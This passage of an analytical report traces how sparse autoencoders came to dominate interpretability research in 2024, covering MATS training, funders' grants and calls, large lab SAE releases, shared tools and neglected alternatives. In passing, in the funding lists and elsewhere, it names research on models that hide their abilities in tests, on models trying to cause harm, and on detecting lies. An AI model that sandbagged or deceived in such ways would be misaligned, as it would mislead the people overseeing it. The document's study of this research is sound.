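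In the first SAE exercise, students train an SAE on a toy model whose features they already know. Some latents stop activating during training, so students learn to restart them, and by the end their SAE recovers every feature. The second exercise uses an SAE trained on a real transformer. Students look for interpretable latents, such as one that activates on opening brackets in code for Django, a web framework, and predicts "django" as the next word. McDougall supplied tests and full solutions, so people could learn the method at home without a mentor. By October 2024 he had expanded the SAE material until it was much larger than the set on superposition, though it was still only one subsection of ARENA's chapter on transformers.

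Code spread in a similar way. *MATS SAE Training* is a public repository of training scripts. Its author had not planned to share it but did so after hearing that other people found it useful.

LASR Labs, a research programme in London, ran from July to September 2024. According to *Apply to LASR Labs*, participants spent the first week assessing about twelve projects, which gave them more say over their topic than an applicant to a single mentor would have. At least two of that summer's groups worked on SAEs. The previous cohort had only five groups, so SAEs were probably a sizeable part of the 2024 programme.

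Both LASR groups found problems. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe latents that seem to have one clear meaning but fail to activate where they should. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on one particular word because a latent for that word already encodes its first letter. The training objective favours this because it penalises one active latent less than two. The other group, under Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, built artificial activations by adding up SAE latents. The model did not respond to these as it did to real activations unless the group also copied some of the statistical and geometric relations between latents.

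Joseph Bloom, who supervised the absorption project at another programme, had been one of Nanda's scholars at MATS only months before. SAEBench, a tool that came out of MATS, later included the group's test for absorption.

Others made similar moves. Conmy was a MATS scholar before he joined Google DeepMind and began to mentor, and he co-wrote four of the fourteen papers in the table. Hoagy Cunningham went to Anthropic, where he and five others wrote a note on training dictionaries that Anthropic published in January 2025. Bloom went on to Decode Research and later to the UK AI Security Institute, where he leads work on model transparency. These careers are the easiest to trace because they went well. MATS followed up 18 scholars from the spring 2024 extension five months later, and three had no job.

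### Did MATS change course?

Early in 2024, MATS decided that too much of its research was on mechanistic interpretability. The subject had accounted for about a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 and 37% of talks by the end of the following winter. Rocket and colleagues called it "relatively over-represented". They planned to reduce its share when they chose mentors and allotted places for the next cohort, and to support more work on evaluations, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that may surpass them) and control (ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm).

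Some readers thought MATS itself had caused the imbalance. In the comments on the retrospective, Akash, who works in AI policy, argued that a cohort's interests depend on how a programme selects people. MATS replied that it could only work with the mentors who were available. It had approached 25 AI governance researchers for the next two cohorts, and seven more had expressed interest. Interpretability had no such shortage, since it attracted more interest than any other subject from both applicants and potential mentors.

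The share of interpretability does seem to have fallen, though the figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Period | What MATS measured | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Scholars' research | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024 | Scholars' research, as planned | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| Early 2026 | Programme as a whole | 26% | 27% | 18% |

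The last row comes from a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, on The Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). Kidd was answering a question about mentors, so his percentages may not match the split among scholars.

MATS went on training about as many interpretability researchers as before, but their share of the cohort fell as the programme grew and added other subjects. The planned 35% of roughly 90 scholars in summer 2024 would be about 32 people, compared with about 28 the previous winter. Even at 26%, the cohort of 120 that MATS was preparing for summer 2026 would include about 31.

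The plan also did not target SAEs specifically. MATS sorted its mentors by broad subject, so a limit on interpretability did not restrict which methods the remaining scholars used. In the winter list, nine of the 19 papers are about interpretability, and three of those nine involve SAEs or transcoders. In the summer list, 11 of the 17 interpretability papers do, a larger share than in any of the samples from the wider field. The lists are small and selective, and the summer one includes papers that scholars finished long after they had left, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But the lists show no sign that SAE work shrank in the cohort that was supposed to correct the balance. By the time MATS announced its plan, the tools and exercises for SAEs were ready and the mentors had learned the method.

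MATS later changed who makes the decisions. Kidd said it now surveys a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations about prospective mentors. It also reserves some places for variety, because the committee may be biased. Mentors kept selecting scholars for longer. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of admissions data, dates the first centralised review of applications to summer 2026, when Nanda still ran a separate process.

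MATS has not published a breakdown of its interpretability work by method, so the share of SAE work in its later cohorts is unknown. The interpretability mentors Kidd named in 2026 still included Nanda and Sharkey. He also singled out the research of Timaeus and Simplex as promising long shots. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, and Simplex studies how networks track the hidden process that generates their data. Both groups already had people mentoring at MATS in 2024, when many scholars there were training SAEs.

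## What did funders ask for and pay for?

Mentors pushed newcomers towards SAEs, but funders do not seem to have done so by favouring SAE projects or asking for them in calls for proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many people starting careers in AI safety, paid for some of the earliest SAE research but spent little of its money on it. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked applicants in February 2025 to look beyond SAEs.

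### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants, such as six-month stipends for independent researchers. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants over those eleven months. The fund approved about 24% of the applications it did not reject at first sight. Zhang (2024) lists most of the recipients in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, with the purpose and month of each grant up to April 2024.

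Only two of the listed grant purposes mention SAEs or sparse coding. Logan Smith received $40,000 to continue using SAEs to find features automatically. Hoagy Cunningham received $35,923 to draft a paper on his sparse coding project at MATS and continue the research. Both grants date from October 2023 and together make up 1.4% of the money paid out. No listed grant purpose from the first four months of 2024 mentions SAEs.

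That count is a minimum because applicants usually wrote the purposes themselves, in a line or two, and some who worked on SAEs did not mention them. Aidan Ewart, who wrote the 2023 SAE paper with Cunningham, got $7,929 for part-time research on the interpretability of language models. Bart Bussmann, Sviatoslav Chalnev and Oscar Balcells had grants for other stated purposes, and all three later co-wrote SAE papers that MATS lists for its summer 2024 cohort. The largest grant in the list, $275,000 to an anonymous recipient, was for an interpretability research platform that may have involved SAEs.

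| What counts as SAE funding | Total | Share of payout |
|---|---|---|
| The two grants that mention SAEs or sparse coding | $75,923 | 1.4% |
| Plus all grants to Bussmann, Chalnev and Balcells, and Ewart's interpretability stipend | $208,265 | 3.9% |
| Plus the anonymous research platform | $483,265 | 9.0% |

The percentages are approximate because the list runs a month past the period the total covers. Another 13 grantees, who received $529,819 between them, asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. Some of that money could have gone to SAEs too.

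The fund gave at least as much to other kinds of interpretability. Thirteen further grants, worth about $544,000, have "mechanistic interpretability" but not SAEs in their stated purpose. Three grants for work on singular learning theory, including $100,000 for Timaeus, total $157,500, about twice what the fund gave to SAEs by name. The fund also paid $40,000 to turn research on activation addition into academic papers. Activation addition steers a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations.

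### Money for people

The fund often backed researchers before they had settled on a topic. It had supported Smith for two years, at $40,000 every six months, and Zhang and colleagues say his stipend was for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. Bussmann received $9,057 in June 2023 to spend two months finding out whether alignment research suited him and which direction to take. A year later he was working on BatchTopK. Chalnev's second grant, in April 2024, was for independent interpretability research that would diversify the field "with more speculative ideas", according to Zhang. He later co-wrote a paper on steering models with SAEs.

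A funder that works this way can pay for a lot of SAE research without preferring it. If 30% of the strong applicants want to study SAEs and the funder is indifferent between methods, about 30% of its grants will go to SAE research. The concentration then comes from whatever shaped the applicants' interests, such as a mentor, a course or a much-discussed paper.

MATS was one such influence and had close links with the fund. The purposes of 16 listed grants mention work that the recipient was doing or had begun at MATS. Rocket and colleagues report that by the end of the winter programme, mentors strongly wanted their scholars' research to continue, giving the average scholar 8.1 out of 10 on this. They also report that more scholars saw funding as an obstacle to their careers than at the start. Many scholars needed a grant to continue a project that a mentor had helped to shape.

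When Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student at Stanford, applied for tuition money, the fund's managers compared him with MATS graduates who were on the borderline for funding. Zhang writes that they thought he was better than the median graduate at coming up with strategic directions, but that he might have less mentorship in alignment than people in the MATS extension.

A grant is weaker evidence of quality if the funder relies on the mentor's opinion. If half of all projects are good, and a competent judge is twice as likely to approve a good project as a bad one, a mentor's approval raises the chance that a project is good from 1/2 to 2/3. If a fund judges the project independently and also approves it, the chance rises to 4/5. If the fund approves it only because the mentor did, the chance stays at 2/3, even though the project appears to have two endorsements.

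The Long-Term Future Fund had some trouble judging SAE research for itself. Linchuan Zhang, its report's main author, called the SAE work of 2023 some of the year's most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability, but admitted to not being an expert. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft objected strongly to its description of the work the fund had supported. The researcher thought Anthropic's paper contained enough evidence to justify further work by others, but the independent research did not. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the technical knowledge to settle it.

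However, the fund had a rule that helped projects outside the main line of research. Zhang and colleagues explain that it leaned towards approving a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the rest were neutral, on the theory that individual enthusiasm is better than consensus at finding big successes.

The link with MATS did not visibly favour SAEs in spring 2024 either. Seven grants from March and April, worth $242,442, mention the MATS extension or the continuation of a MATS project. Their subjects are:

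- training a model to resist harmful changes to its activations
- whether models recognise their own writing
- debate as a way to supervise AI
- singular learning theory
- models that hide their abilities in tests
- removing knowledge from a model
- circuits in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer

Only the last grant is clearly for mechanistic interpretability. These are only the grants whose descriptions mention MATS, so other scholars from the cohort may have received money for SAE research.

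### A higher bar for the whole field

During the same period, the fund decided to be stricter with applications in mechanistic interpretability. According to Zhang and colleagues, recent advances, some by the fund's grantees, had drawn other funders and employers to the field, so the fund's money was less needed there. The fund also hoped to encourage technical work on other parts of AI safety. Its managers described the change as mild to moderate, and many still encouraged people to enter the field.

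Like MATS's plan to reduce its interpretability share, the higher bar applied to interpretability as a whole rather than to one method. An applicant with a new way of studying circuits had to meet the same standard as one proposing another SAE variant. The SAE applicant may even have found it easier to meet, because they could cite published results and show a quick way to get more.

### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

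The most direct statement by a funder about SAEs came in 2025, in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The call announced roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months, with individual grants usually between $50,000 and $5 million. One of its 21 research areas was finding the features that a model represents. In its summary of that area, Open Philanthropy described SAEs as "currently the most widely studied approach" and said that it wanted to diversify beyond them.

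Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, gives reasons for looking beyond SAEs. It calls SAEs and their relatives "a significant breakthrough for identifying representations" and then lists their problems. Features may have a more complicated geometry than a set of separate directions. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct seems to matter, and improved SAEs have not eliminated it. It is unclear how many latents have a single meaning, and latents often don't match the most basic units of the computation. On this last point, the funder cited work led by Bussmann and by Chanin, trainees who had joined the rush to SAEs.

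Open Philanthropy said that small improvements to SAEs might fix these problems, but that many researchers were already working on such improvements. Applicants in this area had to say which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning they meant to address. Thoughtful modifications of SAEs were eligible, but other things being equal, the funder preferred larger, well-motivated departures from existing techniques, because it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape".

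One of its suggested projects was to look for features that are not sparse. A latent for a token's position in the text, for example, might be active on every token. The usual SAE loss penalizes each active latent, so a latent that always has the value 1 gets a thousand times the total penalty of one that has the value 1 on only one token in a thousand. An SAE may therefore represent such a feature badly even when the model relies on it. Other suggestions were to search for features that do not correspond to a single direction, and to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations.

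SAEs remained the standard of comparison even for new methods. Applicants had to define a new method by the weakness of dictionary learning it addressed, and the funder wanted it tested on relevant parts of SAEBench where appropriate. These requirements make sense for methods meant to do the same job as SAEs better, but they fit less well with research on different questions about the model.

SAE researchers could also apply under several other areas concerned with a model's internals. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and warned that it would set a high bar in a few others.

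| Research area | Priority | Connection with SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Starred | Could use SAEs to steer a model, if compared with simpler methods |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Starred | No specific role, but welcomed the use of interpretability results |
| Activation monitoring | Neither | Suggested training probes on SAE latents |
| Finding feature representations | Neither | Required applicants to name a limitation of dictionary learning |
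| Toy models for interpretability | Neither | Suggested studying why SAE latents split into narrower ones |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Neither | Warned against tests that build in popular methods' assumptions |
| Externalising reasoning | Neither | None |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | Suggested using an SAE to replace layers with plain-language questions |

The starred area on applications probably mattered more to SAE researchers than the warning about overfocus. Open Philanthropy observed that people had found few cases in which interpretability methods beat black-box methods, such as prompting, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In its guide, it cited an attempt to reduce bias by steering with SAE latents, which did no better than a well-written prompt. Applicants therefore had to compare their technique with the strongest baselines, both black-box and white-box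 (those that use a model's internals). An SAE project could qualify if it aimed to beat those baselines in a fair comparison, but finding interpretable latents was not enough.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for one alternative to SAEs, designing more transparent models, because it thought the idea had long attracted more interest than its practical prospects deserved. It also worried that it might lack the expertise to pick out the good proposals. It admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. Such a bias limits how far a funder can diversify, because evaluators who know the popular methods best will find unfamiliar ones harder to assess. In the version posted on the Alignment Forum, Open Philanthropy (2025) called the guide "opinionated" and asked readers for feedback on its priorities.

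### Did funders lead, follow or correct?

The Long-Term Future Fund supported sparse coding early, but on a small scale. Cunningham's grant was for drafting a paper on the subject, so he had evidently applied before the two 2023 papers caused excitement about it. But $76,000 is less than one year of stipends at Smith's rate, far too little to explain the concentration on sparse autoencoders in 2024. By then the fund was spreading its interpretability money widely and had become warier of the field as a whole.

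Funders had more influence through MATS, whose budget depended partly on how much funders liked its mentors. A donor who admired a mentor's SAE research could fund a larger cohort, in which that mentor trained several people, without the grant mentioning SAEs. It is unclear how much money MATS received for this reason, because donors also admired the same mentors for other work.

Open Philanthropy tried to correct the concentration, but too late to affect work done in 2024. It accepted initial applications until 15 April 2025, aimed to decide within about two months and expected a typical project to last between six months and two years. A typical project approved in June 2025 would therefore finish between the end of that year and the middle of 2027. The call's wording shows only what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, since the grants depended on who applied and how good their proposals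 were.

Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and the Foresight Institute, any of which may have treated SAEs differently. Researchers employed by Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where some of the largest SAE projects took place, did not need grants.

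## How did laboratories, startups and shared tools add to the concentration?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a very large SAE project between May and July 2024. They had the computing power and engineers to do so, and Google DeepMind gave away nearly everything it built. The website Neuronpedia and the code library SAELens made SAEs easier to inspect and train. These resources let outsiders study SAEs with less computing power and engineering work, though some came too late to explain why so many researchers had already taken up SAEs.

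### Anthropic hired for scale

In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, a job advertisement that was online in April 2024, Anthropic told applicants that superposition had gone "from an open research question to primarily an engineering challenge". It based this claim on *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had studied a one-layer model, so the claim went well beyond the published evidence. But this belief gave Anthropic good reason to hire engineers and build bigger SAEs.

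Anthropic's interpretability team hired ten people in 2023, and the company said in its April newsletter that it expected the team to keep growing substantially through 2025. The advertised salary was $280,000 to $520,000. Applicants needed strong software skills but no background in interpretability, so some of these hires were probably new to the field rather than drawn from work on other methods. Anthropic also had a small alternative effort, a new working group on designing models that would be easier to interpret.

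On 21 May, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published the main result, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They wrote that scaling SAEs had been a major priority for the team since the 2023 paper. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

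About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million working latents. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in this model, which appears to count the dead ones. (Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive.)

The public mostly saw Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which Anthropic had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. It mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, even a recipe for spaghetti. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he loved the demonstration but that it proved little, because people saw the one example that worked and could not tell whether a Statue of Liberty version would have worked too.

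Anthropic used the result to recruit. In the July 2024 version of *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, it described optimising SAEs across many graphics processors and called such work "central to our roadmap". The top of the salary range had risen to $625,000. In both versions, Anthropic also said that it works as one team on a few large research efforts, in the style of big science. This way of working concentrates a company's research, and Anthropic estimated that it employed about a third of the people working full time in mechanistic interpretability.

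Anthropic also recruited people who had helped to spread the method. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, including Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the independent SAE paper of 2023, and Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA exercises. In its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic credits its own team with pioneering dictionary learning for AI models. Amodei is more careful and says that Anthropic found the method in parallel with others.

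Anthropic was still building on this work two years later. According to Amodei, the team moved from single features to circuits made of them. A 2026 version of the job listing *Research Engineer, Interpretability* still describes training dictionary learning models, now across thousands of chips, as well as steering models and checking new models for safety.

### Google DeepMind changed direction

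Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a more varied record before it took up SAEs. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, list four earlier projects:

- a circuit analysis of how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, turns an answer it knows into the right letter on a multiple-choice test
- an attempt to find out how early layers recall facts, which fell short of its goal
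- a faster approximation to activation patching
- Tracr, a tool for building small transformers whose workings researchers already know

By October 2024 the team had, in its words, "focused deeply" on SAEs and had published two new designs, Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 2.0 stays at 2.0. The sparsity penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their sizes, so it doesn't push the strong ones to shrink. The team had people rate latents without telling them which design each came from, and found no loss of interpretability.

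Interpretability was one of three large bets in Google DeepMind's safety group, along with ways of supervising advanced models and tests for dangerous abilities. The group nearly doubled, growing by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a member of the group said its alignment and frontier safety teams, which included the interpretability team, had 30 to 50 people in total, depending on whom you count.

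Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have hired people specifically to work on SAEs, at least by early 2025. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025) does not ask for SAE experience. Rohin Shah, one of the group's leaders, explains that staff outside the frontier safety team generally choose their own projects, provided they can convince him that a project could plausibly help and find enough collaborators to keep it moving.

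The second condition may favour whatever is already popular, because someone with an unusual idea has to recruit colleagues who are busy with something else. Shah also prefers research that uses a large laboratory's advantages, such as computing power. SAEs fit that preference well, unlike linear probes, which almost anyone can train. But Shah was describing his views in 2025 and said he used to worry less about such advantages, so these views may not have guided decisions in early 2024.

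### OpenAI published one big result

OpenAI's main contribution was *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, released on 6 June, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They used the TopK design and two techniques to prevent dead latents, and only 7% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead.

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reported that when GPT-4 ran on an SAE's reconstruction in place of its original activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Earlier papers had used a more lenient measure, which compares how much worse the model predicts text with the SAE's reconstruction and with the activations set to zero. The same SAE scored 98.2% on that measure, but setting the activations to zero makes predictions so much worse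 that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI called its 16 million patterns "oft-interpretable" and shared the paper, code and visualisations. The nine authors worked in or with OpenAI's Superalignment group, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. Willison (2024) noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the previous month.

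| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2024 | 21 May | 6 June | 31 July |
| Model studied | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 |
| Latents | 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million | Over 30 million, spread over 400 SAEs |
| Coverage | One middle layer | One late layer | Every layer of two models, a few of a third |
| Authors | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| What outsiders got | Examples to browse | Code, a viewer and SAEs for GPT-2 small | All the SAEs |

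The author counts are a rough guide to effort, because some authors will have contributed little and other people may have worked on SAEs without being listed.

### What Gemma Scope cost

Outsiders could not build directly on the Claude and GPT-4 results because both models were private. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* to fill that gap. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each level of sparsity counts separately (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Anyone may use them under a permissive licence.

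The project took about 20 petabytes of storage and, according to the paper, over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Nanda recalled the storage correctly in his interview but remembered the computing as about equal to GPT-3's. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), compares it to about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two fully covered models. This was a huge amount of computing for a field where a training run could take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

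An activation from Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so storing 8 billion activations from one place in the model takes about 115 trillion bytes, or roughly 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer of two models, which have 26 and 42 layers, for a total of 204 places. They put the storage for these at about 17 pebibytes, and the longer runs and the third model required further data. They kept the activations on disk because producing them again would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for up to 100 days.

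Training was slow too. With eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, the team could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 latents. At that speed, training one SAE on 8 billion activations from one place in one model takes about 24 hours, if nothing goes wrong.

Lieberum and colleagues put these resources into SAEs even though they considered the technique immature and saw no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably. They covered every layer so that other researchers could trace circuits through a whole model, which SAEs on a single layer do not allow.

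This was a sunk cost. Google DeepMind could not get the money back by giving up on SAEs, so the spending should not have counted as a reason to continue. It is harder to say whether it influenced the team anyway. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covered every size of the Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion SAE and transcoder parameters.

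The two decisions are compatible, because a team can stop treating SAEs as its main research question and still supply them to people who find them useful, especially if it already has the software to make them. The second release also included transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, whereas the first had included them for only one model, and its training technique fixed some flaws in the original SAEs. But a large laboratory was still funding SAE-style tools long after the enthusiasm of 2024 had faded. Other researchers also kept using them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, draws on Gemma Scope 2, which it credits to McDougall and colleagues.

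### Why free SAEs change what people study

Suppose a student has ten weeks for a project and is choosing between SAEs and some untested method. Answering the research question would take four weeks with either. The SAEs would take six weeks to train, while the tools for the untested method would take three weeks to write. The SAE project needs ten weeks and the other needs seven, so the student has a reason to try the new method. Then a laboratory releases free SAEs. The SAE project now needs four weeks and the other still needs seven. The student switches, even though nobody has learned anything about which method gives better answers. (The numbers are invented, but ten weeks is the length of the main research phase at MATS.)

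This is a sensible choice for the student and may be a good one for the field, if SAEs deserve the attention. But the number of people using SAEs is then weaker evidence of their merits, because it partly reflects who paid for the tools.

Lieberum and colleagues released free SAEs to remove a disadvantage SAEs had against simpler methods. Probes and steering vectors (the directions used in activation addition) were already easy to make, while most people outside industry could not train good SAEs for a modern model. The release made SAEs easier to use, bringing them closer to the simple methods in this respect. It gave SAEs an advantage only over methods that also needed a lot of preparation and had no large company to do it for them.

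With Gemma Scope, a student might get a first result on how a language model handles figurative language within a week. On the first day they could type sentences into the online demo and see which latents were active. Google DeepMind gives the example of a latent that responds to idioms, including "hit the nail on the head" and "knock their socks off". The student could then download the SAE, measure the latent on a few hundred sentences of their own, and switch it off to see whether the model still continued the idioms correctly. Since there were SAEs for every layer, they could also look for earlier latents that fed into it.

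A probe for idioms would have taken no longer to train, but it would have given the student only one direction to explore instead of thousands. Activation patching could show which parts of the model mattered for a particular sentence, but not what those parts represented. Nobody had yet released a ready-made decomposition of a language model's weights.

Gemma Scope came out too late to have caused most of the concentration in 2024. The MATS summer cohort had already begun, and the ICLR deadline for the papers on Rigg's list was about two months away. Gemma Scope probably had a modest effect on work published that year and a larger one on work in 2025. Smaller, less polished tools mattered more in the first half of 2024.

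### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players wrote explanations of what individual neurons responded to. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes a version with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, the site dropped the game and began supporting interpretability researchers.

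Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, worked on it full time. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the launch post for the new version, the team offered to host SAEs and give each latent a page showing the texts that activated it most. The first SAEs on the site were for GPT-2 small. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for a year of the work, so its support for SAEs went beyond the two grants that mentioned them by name. Manifund's team were the project's first donors, according to its old fundraising page on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*.

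Neuronpedia had a working product for studying neurons, but gave it up for SAEs because that was what researchers wanted. The switch then added to the field's interest in SAEs, because a newcomer could now inspect one in a browser more easily than almost any other interpretability result. Google DeepMind built on this when it released Gemma Scope, and three people from Neuronpedia helped with the demo. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* invited people to explore SAE latents on Neuronpedia "without writing code".

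SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained, did a similar job for people who wanted to write code. It grew out of scripts that Bloom wrote at MATS and was originally called mats_sae_training. Bloom and Lin's organisation, Decode Research, came to maintain both SAELens and Neuronpedia, so a researcher could train an SAE with SAELens and publish its latents on Neuronpedia. EleutherAI released its own code for training SAEs and automatically labelling their latents.

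The same few people were therefore involved in many of these projects. Bloom, for example, went through MATS, wrote the library, redirected the website and supervised trainees who found a flaw in SAEs. This overlap made the tools work well together, but it also meant that much of the field's shared software came from people who had already chosen SAEs.

The tools did not tie the field to SAEs permanently. Neuronpedia had switched from neurons to SAEs, and SAEs were what it offered in 2024. Its policy is to add new research when groups release it, and it now also hosts methods that explain activations in plain English and one that tracks whether a chatbot is drifting from its usual persona.

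### Goodfire, the clearest case among startups

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its first public product on SAEs. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the company's desktop interface for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Users could see which latents were active and turn them up or down to change the model's answers. Goodfire had trained its own SAE for this and tried to keep the steering from making the model worse at other things. The 2024 version of the post called SAEs the most successful kind of "interpreter model" so far.

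SAEs were a natural choice for a first product because customers can understand a list of named concepts with a slider for each, and don't have to supply labelled data. Nanda, who was disappointed by SAEs on other tasks, still thought they might be useful for consumer products like this one.

Most of the investment came after the boom. The interpretability startup Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 and $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors in the second round. The second round came too late to draw anyone into SAE research in 2024, and the first would have paid perhaps a dozen engineers for a year or two.

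Goodfire's research has since broadened. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq joined from Apollo Research, where they had worked on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights instead of its activations. Another project trains a model to hallucinate less by using the model's internal signs of hallucination as part of the reward. By February 2026 the company had retired its SAE demo and the service that let programmers use it.

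Amodei mentions "a few interpretability-focused companies" but doesn't say what methods they use. Any claim that startups clustered around SAEs in 2024 would rest on one example, Goodfire, which was new and small at the time and adopted a method the laboratories had already made famous.

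## Which approaches received less attention, and were they crowded out?

SAE research could grow in 2024 without taking anything from other methods, because the field was growing too. An approach with few researchers at the end of that year may have lost people to SAEs, grown more slowly than SAEs did, or never had many researchers. Losing people to SAEs is crowding out, but slower growth is crowding out only if some of the people, money or computing power that went to SAEs would otherwise have gone to that approach. A method that was small before SAEs arrived, and stayed small for unrelated reasons, was not crowded out.

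A method's share falls whenever work on SAEs grows faster, even if nobody leaves the method, so shares alone can't show whether SAEs crowded it out. Suppose 45 newcomers start working on SAEs (the numbers here are invented). If six of them would otherwise have worked on another method, that method has lost six people, but if all 45 would have become software engineers, it has lost none.

The best available evidence on whether SAEs crowded out other approaches is who changed topic, who kept their funding, and whether an ignored method gave good results as soon as somebody tried it. Quick results suggest that the method had been neglected, though not necessarily because of SAEs.

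### Linear probes and activation steering

Probes and steering both use a single direction, which can be as simple as the average of a model's activations on text about cats. The blog post *The Story So Far* calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique", and that reputation may have put off ambitious newcomers.

A good direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "indoors" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe that measures "cat" without interference from "indoors" needs the weights (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. Adding (1, 0) strengthens "cat" alone, while adding the probe's weights would also reduce "indoors" by about 0.94.

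Steering was a small research area in 2023, when Gavin counted about 15 people working on it, but it did not decline. The 2024 paper on the refusal direction became the most-cited work on MATS's summer list.

The case that probing was neglected is stronger. Simple probes did better than SAEs when Google DeepMind compared the two in early 2025, and researchers could easily have run that comparison a year earlier. Probes also had less developed evaluation tools. Open Philanthropy referred applicants to SAEBench for testing new ways of finding features, but for probes it said only that the field would benefit from rigorous benchmarks. Still, academics continued to work on other methods. Of the 19 papers at the 2024 BlackboxNLP workshop that examined a model's internals, 17 had nothing to do with SAEs. The mechanistic interpretability movement neglected probes mainly as a baseline.

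Probes and steering have since risen in standing. In the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Pragmatic interpretability* lists them as the typical tools of a separate agenda that works on concrete safety problems instead of complete reverse engineering. In the same survey, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* counts 11 papers on detecting lies and deception, some of which use only a model's outputs, and 44 on sparse coding.

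### Causal abstraction

Researchers in causal abstraction start with a guess about the algorithm a model uses and test it by intervening. Suppose a model can add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then repeats the first run, replacing the part of the activation that should hold 1 + 2 with the same part from the second run, which should hold 4 + 5. If the guess is right, the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In a trained intervention, an optimiser searches for the part to copy, so the researcher doesn't have to pick out a neuron or an attention head.

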